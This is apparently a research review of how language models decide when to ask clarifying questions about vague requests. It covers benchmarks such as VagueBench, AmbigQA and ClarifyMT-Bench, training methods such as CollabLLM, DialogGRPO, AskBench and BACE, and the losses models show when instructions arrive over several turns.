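The method rewards questions that make a good answer easier to predict. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of test cases. With two other simulated users, the best results were 65% and 62%. Later methods apply reinforcement learning to whole dialogues.

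Training the model on its own answers was essential. When Andukuri and colleagues trained it on questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and its win rate fell. Training on GPT-4's gold answers brought the win rate back to 50%, no better than the original model's, because the model learned to mention details the user had never given it.

Another of their tests suggests that better questions contributed only a small part of the 72%. The original model wrote one answer after the trained model's conversation and another after its own. Answers based on the trained model's questions won at most 57% of the time, and the figure returned to 50% after a third round. Andukuri and colleagues attribute this to the original model not having learned to use the conversation. That is plausible, but it also means that much of the improvement came from learning to use the user's answers.

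The gold answers are also a doubtful standard. One user, Zara, is an astrophysicist who has been receiving mysterious letters. GPT-4's gold answer on her job interview compares unexpected questions to the letters, so a question that uncovered them could earn a reward without making the advice more useful. GPT-4 also judged the final answers and may have favoured the kind of personalization it had written. Every user was simulated, which is a concern because Li and colleagues had found that simulated people predicted how the methods would rank for articles and email but not for moral judgments.

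### When a word means different things to different people

Someone may say they value "originality" in essays without having decided whether that means new ideas, an unusual style or an unexpected structure. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) calls such descriptions "soft" and measures a description's softness by how many reasonable interpretations it allows. The interviewer then has to help the person settle on a meaning, since they may not have had one before the conversation.

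They first tested the idea with 62 people and 50 descriptions of school essays. Some participants explained what a description meant to them, and others rated its softness. Descriptions with more interpretations tended to be rated softer, with a correlation of 0.73. Participants often disagreed in their ratings, but the averages were consistent with a separate ranking task.

Clarification usually made descriptions less soft. In dialogues written to narrow a meaning step by step, softness fell by an average of 1.94 points on a five-point scale. But it rose by 0.73 when the speaker introduced a new aspect, and by 0.52 when they contradicted something they had said earlier.

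To estimate softness automatically, a language model writes ten ways a reader might apply a description, and a program measures how different they are. Holter and colleagues' system, AttriFy, converts this difference into a score from 0 to 100 and uses the score to decide when to ask questions. At 65 or above, it only asks questions. Between 30 and 65, it proposes a small program that scores each essay on the quality described, then asks for clarification. At 30 or below, it proposes the scoring program and invites the user to suggest something else.

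Thirty-two people used both AttriFy and an ordinary chat assistant, spending 15 minutes with each. The chat assistant could build the same kind of scoring programs, but produced them at every step. It also asked questions, so the study compares two ways of timing questions and has no condition without them.

Participants rated both systems highly, with no significant differences in how well they could express what they meant or how much control they felt. Mental workload was almost identical, at 43.3 and 43.1 out of 100. For a similar task, 12 people would choose AttriFy, 16 would choose the other assistant, and four had no preference. Of the 28 with a preference, 20 picked the system they had used second. With AttriFy, participants accepted fewer scoring programs on average (7.8 versus 10.2), but these included fewer near-duplicates.

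More conversation did not reliably make meanings clearer by AttriFy's measure. The softness score rose from one answer to the next 46% of the time and fell 48% of the time. When one participant explained "strong reasoning" in increasing detail, asking for empirical evidence and credible sources, the score rose from 39 to 62. People often explain a quality by adding conditions and exceptions, which can make it harder to turn into a single measurement.

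Participants accepted about nine in ten of the programs that either system proposed, but acceptance is weak evidence that a program measured what they meant. When Holter and colleagues ran the programs on 200 essays, 38% gave more than half of the essays a score of zero. Most just looked for words from a fixed list.

Holter and colleagues also warn that too much guidance can steer users toward particular qualities, and some participants described something similar. One said AttriFy kept returning to facts and structure, which was not how they recognized honest writing. Another said it got stuck on whether they preferred ambiguity or neatly resolved endings, which didn't interest them. A third praised it for asking whether clarity was all they looked for in a narrative essay. They had been unsure, and said the question brought out their "real authentic reflection". The study did not record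 what participants valued beforehand, so it can't show whether that question uncovered a preference or helped create one.

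## VagueBench: how often chat assistants ask about vague requests

The model in GATE asked questions because it was instructed to. People rarely give ordinary chat assistants such instructions, so whether they get a question depends largely on the model's default behavior. Rongyu Zhang, Mutian Bao and colleagues built VagueBench to measure this behavior and describe it in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, published in November 2026.

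Earlier tests focused on questions with a few possible readings. CLAMBER, from 2024, tested whether a model could recognize an ambiguous query and write a clarifying question, but it stopped after one exchange. VagueBench also covers requests that leave out essential information, and it allows more than one exchange.

### Taking information out of a request

Zhang and colleagues started with more than 100,000 queries to a commercial assistant, from users who had agreed to share them. They removed greetings, unsafe requests, messages that depended on an earlier conversation, and queries with too little detail. That left 4,930 queries, about 5% of the total, each with a clear aim and enough information for a good answer.

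Two runs of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, separately listed what each user wanted done (the *intents*) and the conditions they had set (the *details*). GPT-5.4 settled any disagreements. The average query had 1.36 intents and 4.63 details. On a sample of 50 queries, two human annotators agreed with the model's lists almost as closely as with each other's.

A language model then wrote two vaguer versions of each query. In the researchers' example, a user wants an article summarized in five bullet points that focus on its economic implications. The *intent-vague* version, "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications", leaves out the task but keeps all the details. The *fully vague* version is "Help me work on this article". On average, intent-vague queries keep 77% of the original intents and details, and fully vague ones keep 18.7%.

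This gives an exact record of what is missing, but no user typed these vague queries. Filters removed the requests that were already vague, and a model then made the clear ones vague. Someone who types "Help me work on this article" may not have decided on five bullet points or any other format, and would then have no ready answer to a question about format. Real requests are often vague, though. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information.

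### The simulated user and the three measures

A newer version of GLM plays the user and reveals only what the assistant asks about. In one example, the user types only "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, at about $120 a person and preferably with a private room. The simulated user reveals every hidden fact that a question matches, or gives a reply such as "you decide for me" if it matches none.

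When the assistant asks "any requirements for your meal?", the simulated user mentions only the occasion, although a real diner might well also mention wanting a private room. The test therefore favors specific questions over the open ones that often worked well in GATE's interviews.

The conversation ends when the assistant answers, when it has recovered everything, or after ten turns. Zhang and colleagues then calculate three measures:

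- Ask rate = first replies that are questions ÷ all queries
- Information recovered per turn = (intents recovered + details recovered) ÷ number of turns spent asking
- Answer coverage = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

R is the share of the user's intents and details that the final answer covers. P is the share of the answer's intents and details that the user actually had. Information per turn counts only conversations in which the assistant asked something.

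Suppose an assistant receives "Help me work on this article". It asks what to do with the article, who wrote it, and how long the result should be. The simulated user says it wants a summary, has nothing to say about the author, and asks for five bullet points. The assistant has recovered two facts in three turns, or 0.67 per turn. It then writes five bullet points about the whole article, plus a historical background and a reading list. The answer covers two of the user's three wishes, so R is 0.67. The user wanted only two of its four elements, so P is 0.5. Coverage is 2 × 0.5 × 0.67 ÷ 1.17, or 0.57.

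Coverage penalizes answers that try to cover several readings of a request. If a user wants a summary and the assistant, unsure of this, also provides a translation, the translation lowers P even if the user is happy to ignore it. Even complete requests don't bring the score close to 1. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on complete queries, so 0.58 is a better baseline than 1 for judging how much it lost when information was missing.

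### How often the models asked

The test used 250 complete queries and both vague versions of each.

| Model | Ask rate, intent-vague | Ask rate, fully vague | Coverage, intent-vague | Coverage, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.46 | 0.36 |
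| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Only GPT-5.4 asked much more often when the details were also missing, but it still asked about only 27 of the 250 queries. The models asked too few questions to show much about the questions' quality. For example, Gemini's 0.80 facts per turn on fully vague queries comes from only nine conversations.

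Two graduate students judged whether 100 of the vague queries warranted a question. They said yes for 96% and 98% of the intent-vague queries and for all the fully vague ones. But they saw the complete query next to each vague one, which made it easy to notice what was missing, such as the writer's interest in economic implications. They also could choose only between asking and answering, and they judged no complete queries for comparison. Their judgments confirm that information was missing, but people who saw only the vague query might have asked much less often.

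Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told Qwen3.5-27B it could ask questions, one at a time, when it thought they were necessary. Its ask rate rose from 1.6% to 38.4% on intent-vague queries and from 2.0% to 47.2% on fully vague ones. But it also rose from 1.6% to 42.8% on complete queries, which equals the average for the two vague sets, so the prompt did not make the model any better at choosing when to ask.

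Zhang and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the model already had the ability to ask and that its training had suppressed it. The model could write questions, but these figures don't show that it could identify which queries needed them. The questions helped most on fully vague queries, where coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Coverage rose only from 0.49 to 0.52 on intent-vague queries and from 0.58 to 0.59 on complete ones. A more elaborate method, which asks when its estimate of uncertainty is high, had a similar problem, asking questions on about 60% of vague queries and 56.4% of complete ones. Training separated the two kinds of query much better.

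These models are no longer the newest. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, dates Claude Sonnet 4.6 to February 2026 and GPT-5.4 to March. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September, and there seem to be no published ask rates for chat models released since then.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with tests that include GPT-5.6, from July. It tested five models as agents on 48 computer tasks. Each task had a complete description and six versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Each model worked in four "harnesses", the software that supplies an agent's context and tools. How often the models asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models, so a chat product may ask more or less often than VagueBench suggests for the model behind it.

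### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

A model may fail to ask for clarification because it doesn't detect that a request is unclear, or it may detect this and answer anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these explanations using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions. Of the 1,000, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

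Su and Cardie gave ten models the questions to answer, then separately asked them to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Nine of the ten recognized between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When answering, no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them, and GPT-4.1 did so on 0.3%. The models that asked the most asked even less often when the prompt included Wikipedia passages about the question.

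The title overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o labeled 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. With both kinds of question weighted equally, the ten models scored between 51% and 62% without the Wikipedia passages, where random guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so for 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones. If these models had asked whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would have asked many people to clarify questions that were already clear.

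The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5, were old by the time the study appeared in May 2026. But low ask rates on this kind of question aren't limited to older models. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA, it asked for clarification on 5.1% of the ambiguous questions. The two studies used different judges and prompts, so comparing them can't show whether models have changed.

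### Longer conversations and difficult users

VagueBench's simulated user is cooperative, whereas in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when a user's reply doesn't help. They collected 1,020 ambiguous queries, some from CLAMBER, and used language models to continue each one with six kinds of simulated user. One answers precisely, and the others are vague, go off the subject, contradict themselves, get facts wrong, or refuse to say more.

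At each turn of these short dialogues, the model had to either ask a clarifying question or answer. Luo and colleagues counted answering as correct if the user had replied precisely or refused to clarify. After other replies, the correct choice was generally to ask again.

The VagueBench paper concludes that models answer too soon, especially as a conversation goes on. GPT-4.1 made the right choice 78% of the time on the first turn and 56% on the third. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, accuracy fell from 87% to 21%.

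Some assistants also asked too many questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95% of the time with vague users but only 37% with precise ones, so it often kept asking after it had what it needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 14.5% of the time with users who declined to explain further or told it to go ahead, when another question was unlikely to achieve much.

This doesn't show in the average score because four of the six kinds of user call for another question. Claude had the second-highest average of the ten models despite its poor results with precise users. The exact scores also need some caution, because Llama-3.1-8B averaged 71% across the kinds of user but never exceeded 53% on any turn, and both figures can't be true of the same set of replies.

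Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to over-ask, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ask rate of under 9% on VagueBench. The models are different versions, but the difference in set-up probably matters more. Luo and colleagues presented clarifying and answering as the two available actions, while VagueBench's standard prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant. The permissive prompt had a similarly large effect on Qwen3.5-27B.

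### When an answer serves as well as a question

A low ask rate on VagueBench doesn't show whether an assistant guesses silently or answers first and lets the user correct it. The judge, a language model, counts a reply as an answer even if it goes on to ask a question. Recommending three Japanese restaurants and then asking about the occasion counts as an answer, and so does a recommendation that begins "Assuming you want something for a business dinner". The ask rate is therefore closer to the share of replies in which the assistant withholds its answer until the user says more.

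Other studies draw the line elsewhere:

- Su and Cardie's judge can mark a reply as both an answer and a question, so their maximum of about 5% already includes mixed replies.
- Luo and colleagues allow only one label per turn. Their own system may qualify an answer with "If you mean X", but the score gives no separate credit for this.
- *AM-Bench* counts any explicit request to the user during a task, even if the agent keeps working.
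- *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) treats a list of two or three readings, each with a short answer, as a form of clarification.

Ask rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. Su and Cardie's result makes it less likely that rates are low only because studies ignore questions added to answers. But their prompt told the models to answer, and their judge had no category for stated assumptions.

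Many of VagueBench's queries may not need a question. "Work on this article, five bullet points" almost certainly asks for a summary, and an assistant that is 90% sure should ask only if the question is very little trouble for the user. "Help me work on this article" gives far less indication of what the user wants. A single target of 100% implies that both kinds of query need a question equally.

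Guessing seems to have lowered the strongest models' coverage scores less than expected. GPT-5.4's score fell only from 0.58 to 0.53 between the two vague versions, although the share of information in the query dropped from 77% to under 19% and the model seldom asked. This may be because a broad answer often includes what the user wanted. Asking could still improve results, since Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.67 on fully vague queries after training.

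Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, compared asking with assuming more directly. On AmbigQA, they told GPT-5.4 to mention any assumptions it made, and a simulated user corrected the wrong ones. The model reached 63.5% accuracy in an average of 1.9 turns. When they told it always to clarify first, it made about a third as many wrong assumptions, but its accuracy was slightly lower (59.8%) and conversations averaged 4.2 turns. It often repeated its questions or asked about things the user had already answered.

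| Task for GPT-5.4 | No instruction to ask: accuracy | Turns | Always clarify: accuracy | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (AmbigQA) | 63.5% | 1.90 | 59.8% | 4.20 |
| Database queries | 66.2% | 1.84 | 61.7% | 3.33 |
| Charts | 69.5% | 1.83 | 70.1% | 2.30 |

But the simulated user checked every answer against its own preferences, whereas a person who asks who played Annie may not realize the answer is about the wrong film. The simulated user could also correct an assumption the assistant had never stated, so the test can't show how much stating assumptions helped.

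In another respect, the test put answers that assume one reading at a disadvantage. Dutta and colleagues created a separate simulated user for each reading of a query. AmbigQA queries had an average of 3.2 readings, so an answer that fits only one can satisfy at most about 31% of these users on the first try. If most real people mean the same film, assuming they mean that film will work far more often.

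A better prompt made asking more efficient. Dutta and colleagues used GPT-5.4's conversations to write eight rules, including to ask only about real ambiguities, to accept the user's answer as final, and to put all questions in one turn. On AmbigQA, accuracy was 64.7% in 2.1 turns. The share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions rose from 31.8% to 39.5%. But the rules also told the model that its queries would be ambiguous, and all of them were, so the test didn't measure whether it would answer complete requests without asking questions.

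The stronger evidence of a fault in VagueBench is that the ask rate barely depends on how vague the query is. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-27B asked about 1.6% of complete queries, 1.6% of intent-vague ones and 2.0% of fully vague ones. A model should ask more when it has less to go on, even if it rarely asks because it relies sensibly on stated assumptions. *CLEAT* (2026), which tests a method for training agents to clarify, reports that methods with similar ask rates on vague instructions can differ substantially in how well they judge when a question is needed. Zhang and colleagues publish ask rates on complete queries only for Qwen3.5-27B and the methods built on it, so the same comparison isn't possible for GPT-5.4, Claude or Gemini.

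Asking more often may also make people less careful with the assistant's answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before replying. Each person received three replies, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

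People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They also accepted 52% of the flawed replies unchanged, compared with 39%. Some of this difference may be because the replies fit their preferences better, since the program picked preferences at random when the assistant hadn't asked. But among people who had answered questions, 37% pointed out the broken requirement when the assistant hadn't asked about that topic, and only 23% did when it had.

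## Training models to ask: DialogGRPO and earlier methods

Qwen3.5-27B asked more questions when it was given permission to, but it asked about complete requests as much as vague ones. Several research groups have tried to teach models to distinguish the two by changing how they are trained. They suspect that ordinary training is one reason models ask too few questions.

After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually refine it with human preferences. Raters read a conversation and rank several possible next replies, and developers train the model to write the kind that raters prefer. Suppose someone asks a question about "football" without saying which sport they mean. One reply gives the answer for soccer, and another asks which sport they mean. A rater who was thinking of soccer will probably prefer the first reply, because the question hasn't produced an answer yet and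 the rater never sees what the model would have done with the user's response.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offered this explanation as speculation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. Their remedy is to let the conversation run for another exchange before judging the reply.

### Scoring a question by the answers it leads to

They used factual questions to which human annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as the one that a particular user wanted. Their method labels replies in four steps:

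1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each clarifying question, every simulated user replies in line with the answer they want, and the model then gives its final answer.
3. A program scores the question by the share of users who got the answer they wanted. It scores the direct answer the same way.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring reply in each pair. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

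If four users type the football question and two of them mean soccer, the direct answer scores 0.5. A clarifying question that leads to the right answer for three of them scores 0.75 and wins. If it leads to the right answer for only two, the scores tie and the direct answer wins, because asking would add an exchange without helping more users.

The researchers compared these labels with those of an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Llama 3 scored 24.8 out of 100 when it answered directly, and 31.5 after training on examples of clarifying questions. Further training with the reward model's labels lowered its score slightly to 30.9, while further training with the labels based on a second exchange raised it to 36.5. With Llama 2 and Gemma, the reward model's labels helped, but less than the new ones did.

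This supports part of the explanation, because judging single replies turned out to be a poor way to find useful questions. But these labels came from comparing questions only with other questions, so the experiment didn't test whether raters mark questions down when comparing them with answers.

Asking also raised Llama 3's score on questions with only one correct answer, from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as a sign that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer even when nothing is ambiguous. The gain may instead have come from hints by the simulated user, which had access to the correct answer. The program threw out replies that contained the answer, but other replies could still point toward it.

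A version that could choose between asking and answering recognized ambiguity poorly. When built on Llama 2, it matched human labels of questions as ambiguous or clear 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random with the same share of direct answers. It was better at recognizing clear questions that it could answer correctly without help (61.9%, compared with 55.4%).

### CollabLLM and its 201 users

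Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. They score a reply by simulating several ways the conversation could continue and averaging the reward for the whole conversation:

reward = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

Task success might be whether the final code passes its tests. Length counts the text the user has to read and write, and λ sets how much length matters. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the computation required.

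In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Llama-3.1-8B immediately wrote code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM, trained from the same model, first asked about the user's preferences. A judge that rated single replies for helpfulness scored the code higher, but the reward that accounted for later turns gave the question a much higher score. This is only one case, but it illustrates the suspected bias against clarifying questions when replies are rated one at a time.

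With simulated users, CollabLLM solved 16.5% of difficult math problems, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original model with a prompt that encouraged questions. The effect of the training also transferred to a test of questions about a passage, where CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

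Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowd workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Each participant chose a topic from a list, answered brief questions about it, and exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant. CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied than the original model's users and spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than people whose assistant was only prompted to ask questions. That assistant often asked unnecessary ones.

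One CollabLLM user said its questions made them think of things they "never thought of", but another complained about having to repeat information. A user of the prompted assistant said it asked "the same questions over and over", and a user of the original model was annoyed that it agreed with almost everything.

The study shows that people can benefit from an assistant that asks questions while they write. It is weaker evidence about everyday requests, because participants were paid and had to complete eight exchanges. They also judged the quality of their own documents.

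### DialogGRPO's graph of conversations

Some versions of CollabLLM simulate conversations throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, which introduced VagueBench, also presents DialogGRPO, which simulates the conversations before training. Its name comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

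DialogGRPO first builds a graph for each training query. Each point in the graph, or *state*, is the set of facts the assistant knows about the user's request, and each question leads from one state to another. The program builds the graph as follows:

1. The first state contains the facts already in the user's query.
2. GLM-5.1, a stronger model that can see the missing facts, writes several candidate questions. The model in training never sees those facts.
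3. A simulated user answers each question, and the program adds any new facts to form the next state. GLM-5.1 then writes more questions from there. The program keeps a question that brings out nothing new as a bad example, but doesn't continue from it.
4. The program merges states that contain the same facts. Asking about the budget and then the location leads to the same state as asking in the opposite order, so the program needs to explore what follows only once. It keeps the shortest conversation that leads there.
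5. A path ends when no facts are missing, when a language model judges that the known facts are enough for a good answer, or when the conversation reaches its maximum length.

Each question then gets two rewards. The immediate reward depends on how many facts it brought out, up to a cap so that one very productive question doesn't dominate:

immediate reward = α × min(new facts, cap)

The lookahead reward measures where the question leads. The program follows several paths through the graph from the new state and averages their results:

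lookahead reward = average of (coverage of the final answer − λ × further questions)

A question's total is the sum of the two. If it brought out nothing, its total is the average lookahead reward at that state minus λ, for the wasted turn. The program then compares the questions that were possible at the same state:

advantage = (question's total − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

weight in training = exp(advantage ÷ β)

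The settings α, λ and β control the influence of the immediate gain, the length of the conversation and the differences between questions. Training makes the model more likely to write each candidate question, in proportion to that question's weight.

Suppose a user types "Palo Alto Japanese food", α is 0.1, λ is 0.05, β is 1, and the cap is two facts. GLM-5.1 generates three candidate questions, and the program follows two paths after each productive question.

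Asking about the budget and a private room reveals two facts. One path then takes two more questions and ends with a coverage of 0.80, for a value of 0.70. The other takes one more question and ends at 0.55, for a value of 0.50. These values average 0.60. Asking what kind of help the user wants reveals only one fact, but the values of its two paths average 0.80. One path ends at a coverage of 0.80 after one more question, for a value of 0.75, and the other ends at 1.00 after three, for a value of 0.85.

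| Candidate question | Immediate reward | Lookahead reward | Total | Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want restaurant recommendations or something else? | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 3.1 |
| What's your budget, and do you need a private room? | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| Do you like spicy food? | None | None | 0.65 | −1.30 | 0.3 |

The question about spicy food elicits no information, so its total is the average lookahead of 0.70 minus 0.05. The budget question would score highest on immediate reward alone. With both rewards, the model learns most strongly from the question about what the user wants, about eleven times as strongly as from the spicy food question.

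### Results on vague and complete queries

The developers trained Qwen3.5-27B on the graphs and compared this training with three other ways of getting the same model to ask questions. The first was a simple prompt. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate the highest-reward paths through the same graphs. The third was Uncertainty of Thoughts (UoT), which needs no training and searches for the question with the highest expected information gain. With eight equally likely possibilities, for example, a question that splits them four and four gains one bit of information, while one that separates a single possibility from the other seven gains 0.54 bits on average.

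| Method | Ask rate: intent-vague | Fully vague | Complete | Coverage: intent-vague | Fully vague | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Prompt | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| UoT | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

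UoT was little better than the prompt at choosing when to ask, and its coverage of complete queries was lower than the original model's. Information gain is easiest to calculate from a list of possibilities, which a request like "help me work on this article" doesn't provide.

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of DialogGRPO's improvement. The comparison between questions added about six percentage points to the ask rate on vague queries and 0.04 to coverage. It also raised facts recovered per turn from 0.64 to 0.76 on intent-vague queries and from 0.80 to 0.87 on fully vague ones.

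A model trained with DialogGRPO seldom asks questions about complete queries, probably mainly because it learned from example conversations in which the assistant stops asking once it knows enough. After supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't compare questions with each other, the model asked about only 6.4% of complete queries. The developers credit DialogGRPO's comparison between questions, arguing that it suppresses asking when no question would gain much. But the formula doesn't do this by itself. Three equally useless questions would each have an advantage of zero and a weight of 1, so training would still make the model more likely to ask them.

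Some of the gain in coverage must have come from better answers rather than better questions, because coverage rose by 0.16 on complete queries, where the model rarely asked anything. The gain on intent-vague queries was about the same, at 0.15. The much larger gain on fully vague queries, 0.29, is the best evidence that the questions themselves helped.

A comparison with CollabLLM on Llama-3.1-8B supports the same conclusion. The DialogGRPO model asked clarifying questions on about 76.6% of intent-vague queries and CollabLLM on about 3.2%, but their coverage was almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.59. On fully vague queries, DialogGRPO asked 82.0% of the time and had coverage of 0.49, while CollabLLM asked 4.4% of the time and had coverage of 0.37. The test favored DialogGRPO, which was trained on the same kind of query, whereas CollabLLM was trained on documents, code and math.

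Both rewards contributed to the result. Without the lookahead reward, Qwen's coverage fell to 0.58 on intent-vague queries and 0.60 on fully vague ones, slightly below supervised fine-tuning. Without the immediate reward, coverage fell less, to 0.60 and 0.66, but the model recovered fewer facts per turn on intent-vague queries (0.68 instead of 0.76).

The ability to ask transferred only weakly to AmbigQA's factual questions. The Qwen model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1%, and a version built on Gemma did so on 34.4%. Their F1 scores of 26.3% and 44.7% imply that about 68% of the queries Qwen asked about were ambiguous, and about 64% of Gemma's. Choosing queries at random would have been right about 56% of the time, since that is Zhang, Knox and Choi's figure for the share of ambiguous queries in the collection. DialogGRPO seems to have trained the models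 to detect missing details in requests like those they trained on, rather than ambiguity in general.

### AskBench and BACE: learning when to stop

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, remove information from exam questions and keep a checklist of what is missing. Their test is called AskBench. During training, a language model checks each question against the list and assigns a fixed reward:

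- −2 for answering during the turns meant for questions
- −0.8 for a question about nothing on the list
- 0.8 for asking about some of the missing items, or 1 for asking about all of them
- 1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one, and −2 for still asking on the last turn

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 61.5% of the incomplete questions correctly, up from 33.2%. It collected every missing item before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. But its accuracy on complete questions also rose, from 65% to 94% on a medical exam and from 31% to 50% on difficult science questions. As with DialogGRPO, some of the improvement therefore came from the model getting better at answering questions, rather than at asking for missing information.

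The rewards give the model no reason to recognize a complete request. On another collection of tasks, it asked questions on 94% of the vague tasks, up from 65%, but the share of clear tasks it answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5%. All the reported shares for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight clear tasks, and the drop may reflect just three of them. Still, one would expect a drop from a reward that penalizes early answers so heavily.

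Khebour and Krishnaswamy's method, BACE, separates writing a question from deciding whether to ask it. In their test, a shopper refers to an item, and the model gets a list of items the shopper could mean. At each turn, a language model writes both a question and an answer. A small additional network, the chooser, estimates which will lead to more reward in the end, given the items still possible. Reinforcement learning changes only the chooser, so correcting a bad decision to ask can't damage the language model's ability to write questions.

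Without training, the language model asked in 52% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 74% of the ambiguous ones. It earned less reward than a model that never asked. BACE's average reward was 0.940, close to the 0.938 of a model trained to imitate ideal behavior. GRPO did worse in the harder cases. This version of GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a redundant question gets as much credit as a useful one.

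| Right item after the right number of questions | BACE | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions needed | 85% | 86% | 66% |
| Three or more needed | 56% | 48% | 25% |

Over 99% of BACE's decisions followed a simple rule: ask while more than one item is still possible. The rule is sensible here because, with two items left, a guess is worth 0 on average and a question that settles which one is meant is worth 0.9. But a programmer could write that rule without training a model. Clear requests also came with only one item on the list, so the model didn't have to detect ambiguity. For a request like "recommend a laptop", drawing up the list of possibilities would be most of the task.

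### Does it hurt to get the details one at a time?

An assistant that asks questions receives its instructions in pieces, and models often handle this badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. All 15 models did worse than when they received the full instruction at once, by an average of 39%. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the same pieces came in a single prompt, so the rewording was not the main cause of the loss.

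The models' reliability fell more than their capability. Performance in the best tenth of attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. Splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause this.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60. If the assistant answers "three hours" before learning that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, it has to change its answer to five. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too early and then relied too heavily on their earlier mistakes. This supports asking first, because an assistant that waits for the missing facts has no earlier wrong answer to rely on. But the models also tended to neglect information from the middle of a conversation, which could still affect an assistant after a long series of questions.

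The assistant could gather the details and then start again with one complete request. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the information arrived in pieces, 76.6% when the user repeated everything at the end, and 90.9% when it received the same pieces together in a fresh prompt. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of models that look up documents before answering, also found that combining the conversation into one request could remove the loss entirely for some types of search.

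When Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, distinguish late-arriving details from changes of mind and changes of task. The results below are for GPT-5.5 when the user revealed details over three turns.

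| Task | Problems | Everything at once | Details over three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 200 | 99% | 96% |
| Database queries | 100 | 80% | 76% |
| Search | 100 | 65% | 46% |
| Software repair | 50 | 86% | 80% |

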